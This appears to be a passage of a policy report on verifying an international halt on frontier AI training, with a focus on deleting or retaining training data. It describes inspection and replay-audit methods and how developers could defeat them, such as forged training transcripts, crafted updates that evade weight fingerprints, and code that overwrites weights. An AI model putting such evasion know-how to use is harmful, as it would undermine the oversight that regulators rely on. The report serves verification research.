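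The FTC may also use such orders less in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view these orders as "the more extreme measures".

The Cambridge Analytica affair shows the risk of accepting a certificate of deletion without checking it. In December 2015, a newspaper revealed that the British political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that the quiz had exposed the data of up to 87 million people. It asked those involved to delete the data and certify in writing that they had done so, but did not inspect their computers. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy, said he only had to tick a box, sign the form and send it back.

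Wylie went to the press in March 2018, and the *New York Times* reported that its journalists had seen some of the raw data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that treating the matter as closed had been a mistake. Britain's privacy regulator announced that it would seek a warrant to search the consultancy's offices and got inside four days later, which left more than enough time for someone to hide a hard drive.

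In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had been in bankruptcy for more than a year, to destroy the data. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study of orders to delete models, the agency first used the remedy that same year.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Datasets can also survive when their owners sincerely want them gone. In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photos of celebrities and other people. Duke University researchers withdrew DukeMTMC, a collection of video of people walking across campus. Both had drawn criticism because the people in them had not agreed to take part.

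*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third collection of faces. Researchers were still using both withdrawn datasets in papers published many months after the withdrawals. Copies remained on file-sharing sites, and other groups had published modified versions under new names. The original owners did not control these versions, and nobody was responsible for finding the copies.

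A frontier company's private data would be easier to contain because the company has not released it publicly. But Peng and colleagues could find the surviving copies only because researchers named them in papers, and a government hiding a corpus would not do that. With either public or private data, an inspector who searched only for exact copies of a file would miss versions that had been cleaned, renamed or rewritten.

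### Weapons documents in Iraq and Iran

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from a special UN commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could go almost anywhere in the country at short notice. In September 1991, a team of inspectors in Baghdad found documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up the documents.

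Even so, Iraq kept a far larger collection hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, the Iraqi government led inspectors to his chicken farm, where they found boxes containing more than half a million pages, and blamed him for hiding them. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991 but kept designs and other records. A state might similarly delete its model weights but keep the data it would use to train them again.

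Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on centrifuges for enriching uranium, kept another set of documents hidden for longer. He buried designs and some key parts in his garden, where they remained through two periods of inspections until he handed them to the Americans after the 2003 invasion.

In December 2015, the IAEA closed a long inquiry into Iran's past nuclear weapons work, concluding that the country had run a coordinated programme until 2003. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into the Tehran warehouse where Iran kept its records of the programme and took what Israel described as 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Prime Minister Netanyahu presented them to the press in April. Iran called the documents fake, but American officials judged them genuine. IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared.

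Iraq is a closer precedent than Iran for an order to destroy data, because the 2015 nuclear agreement did not require Iran to destroy its old records and the IAEA was not searching for an archive. Iran's case mainly shows that a state can hide a large archive from inspectors. In both countries, a defector or spies exposed what years of inspections had missed. Such cases become known only when concealment fails, so they cannot show how often it succeeds.

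Hiding data would also be easier than hiding these papers. Israel said the material it took from Tehran weighed half a tonne. The half a million pages from the chicken farm would take up about 1.5 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a memory stick.

### Witnesses

People are the best remaining source of evidence. Scher examined 28 ways of verifying limits on AI research and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. His model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American programme that pays people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

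Unlike a secret research project, which needs staff and chips, a hidden dataset needs only someone who remembers where it is. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that n people keep it for t years is 0.99^(nt). With 300 people, the secret has a 95% chance of coming out in the first year. With five people, the chance is 5% in the first year and only 40% after ten years. The 1% figure is illustrative, and a large reward or a change of government could raise it considerably.

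Whistleblowers would be more useful for establishing what a developer had before the halt than for finding a copy hidden afterwards. Hundreds of engineers may know that a company had a certain collection of training environments, even if only two people know that a copy is on a drive in a bank vault. If the company left that collection out of its declaration, any of those engineers could expose the omission.

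Inspectors could get the same information through interviews, without waiting for someone to volunteer it. They could ask engineers separately where the company kept its backups, which suppliers had copies and who had access, then compare the answers with each other and with the company's records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

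Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by inspectors. That oversight could stop an honest witness from speaking, as many people feared in Iraq, where government minders sat in on interviews. He also proposes research into better lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable.

### Inspections, records and penalties

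Inspections work better once a witness has told inspectors where to look. The chemical weapons treaty allows inspectors to visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state cannot refuse. No government has yet requested such a visit. For AI, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of buildings and computers.

Inspectors would also have to recognise forbidden data when they found it. They could keep a list of short fingerprints computed from the destroyed documents and compare it with the files on a seized disk. Simple fingerprints would miss altered copies, and encryption would prevent the comparison unless the owner gave up the key. An agreement could treat refusal to unlock a disk as a breach. The list would also need protection, because someone with a raw crawl could use it to pick out the same documents.

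These checks depend on an inventory made before anyone deletes data. It should list each dataset, its backups, the suppliers with copies and the people who had access. Companies already have a legal reason to keep some of these records. After the Bartz settlement, National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) advised developers to document where their data came from and to check whether they still held copies they no longer needed for training. An agreement could also adopt the Bartz judge's approach to missing evidence and count gaps in the inventory against the developer.

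Several people could then sign the declaration of destruction. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly state that their organisation is not doing forbidden research, and employees could make similar statements about stored data. He bases the idea on the American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. He considers the method cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Even so, a company that wanted to cheat would have to find several people willing to risk prison.

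Penalties should distinguish between hiding copies and overlooking them, because a company that can't count its copies will probably miss some. If reporting a forgotten backup brought the same punishment as hiding one, employees who found a backup would have good reason to say nothing. They would report more copies if they were given a period in which to do so without penalty.

Criminal penalties are weakest when the government orders the concealment, since it controls the courts that would try the case. Other states could impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but only after discovering the concealment. In such cases, inspectors would depend mostly on informants, and on promises of money and safety abroad to persuade them to come forward.

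## Checking what data a model is trained on

Inspectors could check which data goes into each training run (verification of use) instead of which data a developer stores. The developer could keep its archives but would break the agreement by training on the forbidden parts. Inspectors have more to examine in a training run than on a stored hard drive, because a run occupies chips for days or months and changes the weights at every step. The approach suits rules such as Scher's proposed limits on code and AI-generated text, which apply to training, not storage. But it works only while inspectors have access to the chips, and the developer still has the data if the agreement ends.

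### Training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a basic method for checking what data a model was trained on. The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the training settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). Repeating the whole run would cost an inspector too much, but the inspector can load one checkpoint, train on the data listed next, and see whether the result matches the following checkpoint.

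Inspectors also need evidence that the transcript describes what the chips really did. In Shavit's design, software built into each chip copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and stores a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for transcripts that lead to the hashed weights.

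Shavit estimated that a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, about half the current number. Smaller runs would also require more inspections, about ten times as many for runs of 10^24 FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins.

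A dishonest developer might invent a transcript. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that forged records can pass an early version of the replay check at a lower cost than honest training. A forger can choose starting weights close to the finished model, or arrange the data so that each step moves the weights in a convenient direction. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, prevent both tricks by taking these choices away from the developer. Their procedure has six steps:

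1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would change the entire order.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
4. The inspector recomputes the seed and checks that the starting weights and data order follow from it.
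5. The inspector tests the checkpoints on a small sample of the data.
6. The inspector replays some of the segments between checkpoints.

The fifth step works because a model does slightly better on text it was just trained on, and the advantage then fades. If the developer skipped some of the text it declared, the model won't show this temporary improvement on that text. When run on 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting replay. Because chips introduce small random differences, the inspector accepts a replay if the gap between its result and the reported checkpoint is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

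Choi and colleagues tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They divided its training into 18 segments and secretly added text to one of them, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from a collection of program code. The memory test did not detect the addition, because an inspector cannot test for text that nobody has declared. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay confirmed the discrepancy. A smaller addition in a few segments would go undetected. Without a warning sign, an inspector who replayed two of the 18 segments at random would have an 11% chance of choosing the altered one.

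The method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training and the developer cannot fix its order beforehand. This stage uses professional training environments, which are among the hardest data to replace.

Inspectors would also need access to secret data and weights. Shavit suggests a trusted cluster, a set of chips examined by both sides and with no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes at first, then load the matching files onto the cluster for the replay. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and think most of the methods they reviewed need years of further work.

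### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every update, meaning each adjustment of the weights after the model reads a batch of data. They designed their system to help researchers trust one another's published results, but an arms inspector faces much the same problem. Recording software runs alongside the training program and stores three things for each update:

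- Fingerprints of the weights before and after the update.
- Hashes of the optimiser state before and after the update. The optimiser state holds running averages that help determine the size of the next adjustment.
- Hashes of the data batch.

Each record also contains a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a key that the software uses only once. Changing an old record would therefore break the chain. The software stores an update's fingerprints before deciding at random whether to replay it, so the developer cannot cheat only on updates that will go unchecked. In the main tests, the software replayed 1% of updates.

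The weight fingerprint has to be quick to compute, so the software multiplies each matrix of weights by a much narrower matrix of random numbers and hashes the product. If the narrow matrix has l columns, any change to a row of weights that leaves the product the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row, so a developer cannot hide a change to just a few weights.

The software hashes each whole batch of data and also computes a code for every overlapping run of tokens of a chosen length. Anyone who has a passage can later search the record for it, without the developer publishing the rest of its data. If inspectors had computed the same codes for a dataset before it was destroyed, they could check whether a later model was trained on verbatim passages from it.

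Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In the main tests, on two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In tests on a 100-million-weight model, replaying 1% of updates caught almost all additions, omissions and substitutions large enough to affect the model meaningfully. An older statistical method could not reliably detect additions.

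These results depend on several assumptions:

- The developer cannot forge, copy or alter the recording software, even though it runs on the developer's own machines.
- The verifier has the starting weights and optimiser state.
- Each run gets one registered attempt, and abandoning it counts as a failure. Otherwise a developer could repeat a dishonest run until the random checks missed the cheating.
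- The update program is small enough that the developer cannot hide a dataset inside it.

The first assumption is the least likely to hold against a state. The software protects its keys by disguising its code. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed, but they did not commission a professional security audit. An intelligence agency would have far more time and complete physical control of the machines. Shavit writes that hardware security experts generally expect such control to defeat a chip's built-in protections. Inspectors could instead replay the updates on a trusted cluster, but they would need the developer's data.

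The starting weights matter most in post-training. If a developer starts with a well-known public model, inspectors can confirm that the weights match the published ones. A private starting model needs its own record, or it could hide years of undeclared training.

The tests are also far from frontier scale. The 2-billion-weight model ran on two chips, and the overhead measurements covered 100 million tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model has 16 times as many weights, and its training used 512 times as many chips and about 55,000 times as many tokens. If the time overhead stayed at 19%, its 56-day training run would take about 67 days. Nobody has shown that the system works reliably across thousands of chips, where machines fail and developers restart from checkpoints.

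### The chance of catching undeclared updates

Suppose a developer makes k undeclared updates and the software replays each update with probability p. The chance of missing one of them is 1 − p, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 1% of updates replayed and 100 undeclared updates, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

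| Undeclared updates | 1% replayed | 5% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula. Replaying 1% of the updates is as likely to catch three hundred bad ones among a million as among a thousand, although the larger replay takes far more compute.

The formula holds if the software chooses each update independently, the developer has committed to its records before the choice, and replaying a bad update always exposes it. If inspectors instead choose a fixed number of updates, the result differs slightly. When 10 of 200 updates are bad and inspectors choose 10 to replay, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact chance of catching at least one bad update as 40.85%, compared with 40.1% from the formula. Replaying a correct update made after a bad one does not expose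 the bad one, because the training program computed the later update correctly from the altered weights.

Training Witnesses does not guarantee that a replay will expose a bad update. An ordinary batch of undeclared data would change the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full. But a developer might construct an update that leaves both the optimiser state and the weight fingerprint correct. The only remaining check would then be a comparison of one randomly chosen weight. If the forged update altered one weight in a thousand, a 1% replay rate would give a 0.001% chance of catching it, and a 0.3% chance of catching at least one of 300 such updates. Liu and Sharma tried to train a 100-million-weight model to evade the fingerprint in this way, and the fingerprint detected every result they plotted, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it works for a model of that size.

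Malicious training code could also defeat a replay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that overwrites the model's weights with finished weights hidden in the data. Replaying that program would reproduce the reported result exactly. The paper suggests requiring the code to follow the standard structure of training, in which each change to the weights comes from the model's errors on a batch.

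Replaying 1% of updates can take much more computation than 1% of the training run. If a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, an inspector examining one random update must repeat an average of about 500 to reach it. Training Witnesses avoids this by replaying an update while the machine can still recover the previous state. Xia and colleagues tried to save work by prioritizing updates with unusual errors or weight changes. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests for altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test for skipped updates, which left no unusual signs.

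Exact replay is also difficult in practice. *OVIG* (2026) says that heavily optimised training systems often produce different results when a run is repeated, although Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 updates exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

### Checking 90% or 100% of the data

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, which they define as work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Their methods include security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, and interviews with staff. They warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

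A rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data falls within the scope of their methods, but a rule covering 100% may not, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. This distinction matters a great deal for retained data, and it applies to any method that relies on sampling or approximate measurements of computing. The 90% figure is an example, not a measured limit.

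A check that accounts for 90% of the training data may be good enough for ordinary web text, because secretly replacing a tenth of the pages with slightly better ones would probably improve the model only a little. But the same check could miss a reasoning archive like DeepSeek-R1's. A tenth of a 5.5-trillion-token corpus is 550 billion tokens, 128 times the size of that archive. A check that accounted for 90% of chip-hours could likewise miss all of R1's post-training, which used about 5% of the chip-hours for pretraining and post-training combined.

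Even smaller sets can be useful. Student models have improved on four tests after training on 1,250 reasoning traces. If the traces were as long as R1's, training a 32-billion-weight model on them for three passes would take about 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in ten minutes at 40% of their peak speed. To enforce a rule on every token, inspectors would have to account for every ten minutes of activity on every small group of chips.

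Inspectors can do better when the developer declares its post-training. With batches of 64 traces, three passes through 1,250 traces take about 60 updates, and a 1% replay rate would have a 45% chance of catching at least one of them. But the stage is short enough that inspectors could replay all of it. An agreement could therefore set a low replay rate for pretraining and 100% for post-training on fixed datasets. Inspectors would also need to check that the model in use has the same weights as the final checkpoint, in case the developer trained it further.

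Reinforcement learning would still be a problem. Training Witnesses records each batch as it arrives, so it does not require the data to be known in advance, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on ordinary pretraining. Such a record would show which attempts the model learned from, but not whether they came from a permitted environment or one the developer should have destroyed. Inspectors would also have to check the environment and its grader.

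Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, are also most promising for small datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that a developer used only approved examples, which fail if the developer used any others. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) presents fine-tuning as a natural place to start, because developers can leave most of the weights fixed and train a small addition.

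Proofs for frontier pretraining are much further off. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but Liu and Sharma describe that paper's design as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

### Honest records of forbidden data

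A perfect transcript shows what data a model was trained on, but inspectors must still decide whether the agreement allowed that data. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the developer has declared from their scope, because replaying training on it succeeds just as it would with any other data.

Searching for known passages is the easiest check, but it would miss a forbidden archive that a small model had rewritten. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the data's word statistics with those of ordinary text, having an AI model inspect the data, or asking the developer to show where a random sample came from. The developer could point to a place in a public dataset, name a supplier, or provide the program that generated the text. But suppliers can lie, and someone could plant material in a public dataset before citing it.

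A cap on AI-generated text would be hard to apply without such records. Suppose an agreement capped AI text at 5% and a corpus contained 1%. A detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of human text, the rate Graphite found, would flag about 5.2% of the corpus, and a compliant developer would appear to have exceeded the cap. Inspectors could subtract the expected errors, but the error rate probably varies with the type of writing, and a dishonest developer could edit its AI text until the detector missed it.

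### Training on undeclared chips

Transcripts cover only the runs a developer declares, so inspectors also have to show that the data centre had no capacity left for another run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computing inspectors could rule out from power readings on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings alone could not rule out hidden computing equal to 116% of the declared capacity. Under the strictest conditions, which included repeating the declared work, that figure fell to 5.9%.

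Even 5.9% is a lot of compute for a small dataset. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, it would equal the full capacity of 590 chips. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could train a 32-billion-weight model on DeepSeek-R1's archive in two to three hours.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes closing this gap by hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre and requiring the developer to match it to declared work. The method does not cover chips outside the data centre, so an unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s could do the same training in days without leaving inspectors a record to check.

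## How retained data affects the stability of an agreement

Inspectors cannot reliably find hidden copies of a dataset, so two rival powers that signed a halt would each have to assume the other might still be able to rebuild its models quickly. Whether they honoured the agreement would depend partly on how much either could gain by breaking it first. Strategists have debated the same problem for nuclear weapons since the 1940s.

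### Schelling on rearmament

In *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a disarmed world would still have the means to rearm, so its stability would depend on whether rearming first gave a country an advantage. If it did, each country would fear that the other was about to rearm, and might rearm for that reason alone.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, returned to the argument after several former American officials had revived the idea of abolition. He thought the useful question about any country was how many nuclear weapons it could produce and how soon. He compared this to Switzerland, which has no real army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons, while India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks.

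Schelling expected former nuclear powers to race to rebuild their arsenals in a serious crisis. The winner might bomb its rival's weapons facilities, or threaten to do so unless the rival let inspectors search for them. Governments would keep rebuilding plans ready to start immediately and choose their targets in advance. "It would be a nervous world," he wrote. He also saw calmer possibilities, in which states either made it known that they would promptly match any rearmament or agreed to rebuild small arsenals together under the inspections already in place.

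Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* had earlier described how speed can make a crisis worse. In a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria, he explains that railways allowed the armies of 1914 to reach the border within days. Planners became obsessed with getting there first, and their timetables were so intricate that any pause would have caused chaos.

### Virtual nuclear arsenals

Other writers thought that the ability to rearm could help keep the peace. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. No international body could defend a nuclear plant against its host country, so the report proposed placing similar plants in several countries. If one government seized its plants, the others could then seize theirs.

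Jonathan Schell, a disarmament activist, developed the idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted states to give up their nuclear weapons but keep an agreed level of readiness to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory". Later writers called this capability a virtual nuclear arsenal.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz replied that only finished weapons deter. He expected states with virtual arsenals to worry constantly that a rival could rebuild faster. He also feared that an aggressor could seize territory while its victim was still rearming, then count on the victim not to start a nuclear war to get it back. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on virtual arsenals, thought states were very unlikely to fire weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is not convinced, because the state that rearmed first would have a strong incentive to strike unless its rival's facilities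 were safe from attack.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, questions how much a state would gain by winning a race to rearm. He thinks Schelling relies too heavily on the notion that a state could rule the world with a handful of nuclear weapons. This disagreement also matters for AI, because nobody knows how much a state could do with a frontier model that its rival would match a few months later.

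None of these writers discussed training data, so applying their reasoning to it is an inference. The example that follows is this report's own and uses round numbers.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states have destroyed the weights of their frontier models, and each would need 12 months to rebuild a model. One starts rebuilding in secret. The other discovers this after three months and immediately starts its own rebuild. The first state finishes in month 12 and the second in month 15, so the first leads by three months.

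Now suppose the cheat had also hidden a copy of its training data, which cuts its rebuilding time to six months. It finishes in month 6, but its rival still finishes in month 15. The lead grows to nine months. In general,

lead = D + T_rival − T_cheat,

where D is the time it takes to detect the cheating and each T is the time that state needs to rebuild. Other governments also care about how long they have to stop the cheat after they discover it, which is T_cheat − D.

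| Who has kept its data | Cheat finishes | Rival finishes | Cheat's lead | Time left to stop the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months | 9 months |
| Only the cheat | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Both states | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Only the rival | Month 12 | Month 9 | None, as it finishes 3 months later | 9 months |

The six-month saving is an assumption, though the earlier model of rebuilding time suggests it is plausible for a state with about 1,000 H100s. A state with 100,000 H100s would save that much time on an AI model of the same size only if it would otherwise have to remake something that takes a long time to produce, such as a collection of professional training environments.

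### When equal stocks deter cheating

When two states' data is equally good, a state that cheats gains a lead equal to the detection time, whether both kept their data or both destroyed it. Keeping the data makes a difference if one state has a hidden copy. Suppose detection takes three months and a state needs a six-month lead to gain anything lasting. If both states openly keep their data, a hidden copy adds nothing, and the three-month lead from cheating is too short. If both have promised to destroy their data, a state with a hidden copy gains a nine-month lead by cheating, which is long enough.

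Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, made a similar argument about warheads. According to Ford, Kahn thought that two states with fairly large arsenals could tolerate the discovery of a few hidden weapons, whereas complete disarmament would work only if nobody cheated.

Equal stocks of retained data do not deter cheating if a three-month lead is enough to gain a lasting advantage. A rebuilt model might disable the rival's data centres, or speed up AI research so much that the rival never caught up. As in Waltz's example of seized territory, the cheating state would need to be ahead only briefly to take something it could keep. Cheating would then be worthwhile whether or not the states had kept their data, and the data would only shorten the race. With it, the states would finish in months 6 and 9 instead of 12 and 15, and other governments would have three months to intervene instead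 of nine.

Retained data lets a state that cheats rebuild sooner, which leaves other states less time to respond. This matters a great deal for the draft treaty because it relies more on stopping a violator than on matching it. MIRI describes measures that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. If these took five months to work after the cheating was detected, they could stop a state that needed 12 months to rebuild but might be too late to stop one that needed six. MIRI accepts that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other states with their own chips might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

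Deterrence by matching also requires a prompt response. If the rival's government argued for four months about whether the evidence was good enough, the cheater's lead would grow from three months to seven. The rival could protect its data more easily than a weapons factory, by keeping encrypted copies in several places, but its chips would have to survive too, and a large data centre is hard to hide or move.

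The United States and China are also unlikely to start with equal stocks of data. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and some of that lead may come from better data. If both countries kept everything, the United States would probably keep part of its advantage, so China might prefer that both destroy their stocks.

The stocks might not stay equal, either. Developers can improve their data with small training runs, so Waltz's worry about a contest in rebuilding speed applies here. Suppose both states initially need six months to rebuild, and one cuts its time to four. If that state cheated, its lead would be five months instead of three, while the slower state's lead from cheating would fall from three months to one. In New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, Ford warns that a power that expects to rebuild more slowly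 has a reason to start sooner in a crisis. In this example, the slower state would have to start two months before the faster one to finish at the same time.

Fear could lead a state to cheat on an agreement even if it did not want to dominate its rival. *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2016) examines which conditions would give states the least incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might. For retained training data, one such condition is probably that each state can tell roughly how quickly the other could rebuild its frontier AI.

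The example treats governments as calculating players, an assumption that the political scientist Harald Müller criticises in both Schelling's and Waltz's work. A government might honour a halt even if it could gain by breaking it. Finke expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations if no signatory can physically shut down another's chips.

### Legitimate reasons to keep data

An operator might need training data to fix a fault in a permitted model through further training. Testers need to know whether the model saw their questions in training, because a high score could then reflect memory. Training environments can also serve as tests.

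Safety researchers have a stronger claim to the full collection. To find out why a model behaves badly, they may want to search its training data for suspect documents, then train a small model without them. This would not work on a sample that left those documents out.

A developer may have a legal duty to keep data for a lawsuit, as Anthropic may for some of its pirated books. A treaty that ordered developers to destroy their data would have to override such duties in each country's law or let someone keep a copy as evidence.

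A halt may end, and this is the reason for keeping data that applies to the most data. Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the halt for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Developers that had destroyed all their training data would then need months or years to remake it for work that had become legal.

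Finke notes that if an agreement had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse could use the time before expiry to prepare. Improving data would be an obvious way to do so. If both states started training openly on the day the halt ended, detection time would no longer matter. The lead would be the difference between their rebuilding times, or six months if only one had kept its data. The state that had kept its data would therefore have a reason to oppose an extension, while its rival might want to start before the halt ended.

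Few of these uses require a developer to hold a complete copy that is ready for training. Safety researchers could search the data at a supervised site, and a court needs only a preserved copy. Developers would need the whole collection only when training resumed.

### Four policies for retained data

An agreement could require developers to destroy their data, place it in joint custody, or declare it and keep it, or it could leave the data alone. No draft agreement compares these options, so the comparison below is an inference from the two-state example. It assumes that both states' data is equally good and that releasing data from custody takes one month.

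| Policy | Cheat's lead without a hidden copy | Cheat's lead with a hidden copy | Cost | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 3 months | 9 months | High if development resumes | That known devices are empty |
| Joint custody under seal | None, as it finishes 2 months later | 4 months | Moderate, for secure sites and staff | That the sealed copy is intact |
| Declared retention with recorded hashes | 3 months | 3 months | Low | That declared files are unchanged |
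| Unrestricted retention | 3 months, or more if its data improves | The same | Lowest | Nothing |

Destroying retained data gives other governments nine months to stop a government that complied with the destruction order but then breaks the agreement. However, a hidden copy is worth more under this policy than under any other. The main drawback is the loss of material that took years to build.

Under joint custody, each state's developers would encrypt their data, hand it over and delete their own copies. Through a method called secret sharing, the two states and a neutral body would each hold a share of the key, and any two shares would open the files. If the key is a number K and a is another number chosen at random, the three shares are K + a, K + 2a and K + 3a. For example, if K is 7 and a is 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. Anyone with the first two can subtract them to find that a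 is 3, so K is 10 − 3 = 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. The developer must never see the key, so the encryption would have to run on a machine that all three parties trust.

The neutral body matters because a cheating state would refuse to help its rival. Any two shares would be enough to release the honest state's data, so the honest state and the neutral body could do it together once they had proof of a breach. If the release took a month, the honest state would start rebuilding in month 4 and finish in month 10, two months before a cheating state that had no hidden copy. If the release took six months, the honest state would finish in month 15, no sooner than if it had destroyed its data. The neutral body would therefore have to decide quickly, while still rejecting false accusations from a state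 that only wanted its data back.

Schelling distrusted strategic escrow, a related idea for nuclear weapons in which states would store their warheads under international supervision, away from the missiles. An enemy could disable a state's nuclear force by attacking the store or the route between the warheads and the missiles. Encrypted data is less vulnerable because custodians can keep copies in several countries, and a state that seized one would still lack the key. But opening the files during a crisis could alarm a rival, which might see it as preparation to break out of the agreement.

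Declared retention would let developers keep and use their data after inspectors had recorded a hash of every file. On later visits, inspectors could rehash randomly chosen files and compare the results with the record. They could also require monitored training runs to use only recorded files. The hashes would not reveal undeclared data or show whether the two states' collections were equally good. However, a secret copy of a declared file would give its owner no advantage, so inspectors could concentrate on looking for new data.

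This policy would also keep people employed to maintain the data. Ford cites Müller's objection that virtual arsenals would preserve institutions with an interest in preventing complete abolition. Data teams might likewise press for an early end to the halt.

Unrestricted retention requires almost no administration, but it leaves each state unsure how fast the other could rebuild. A cautious government would assume that its rival had spent the halt improving its data, and would improve its own in response.

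An agreement could apply different policies to different kinds of data. Joint custody suits professional training environments and the stored outputs of destroyed models, which are small and hard to replace. Declared retention is probably enough for private web text, since good public corpora limit the lead a state could gain from it. Destruction makes the most sense if other governments could stop a rebuild within nine months but not within three, and if they had good evidence, such as testimony from many engineers, that nobody had kept a copy.
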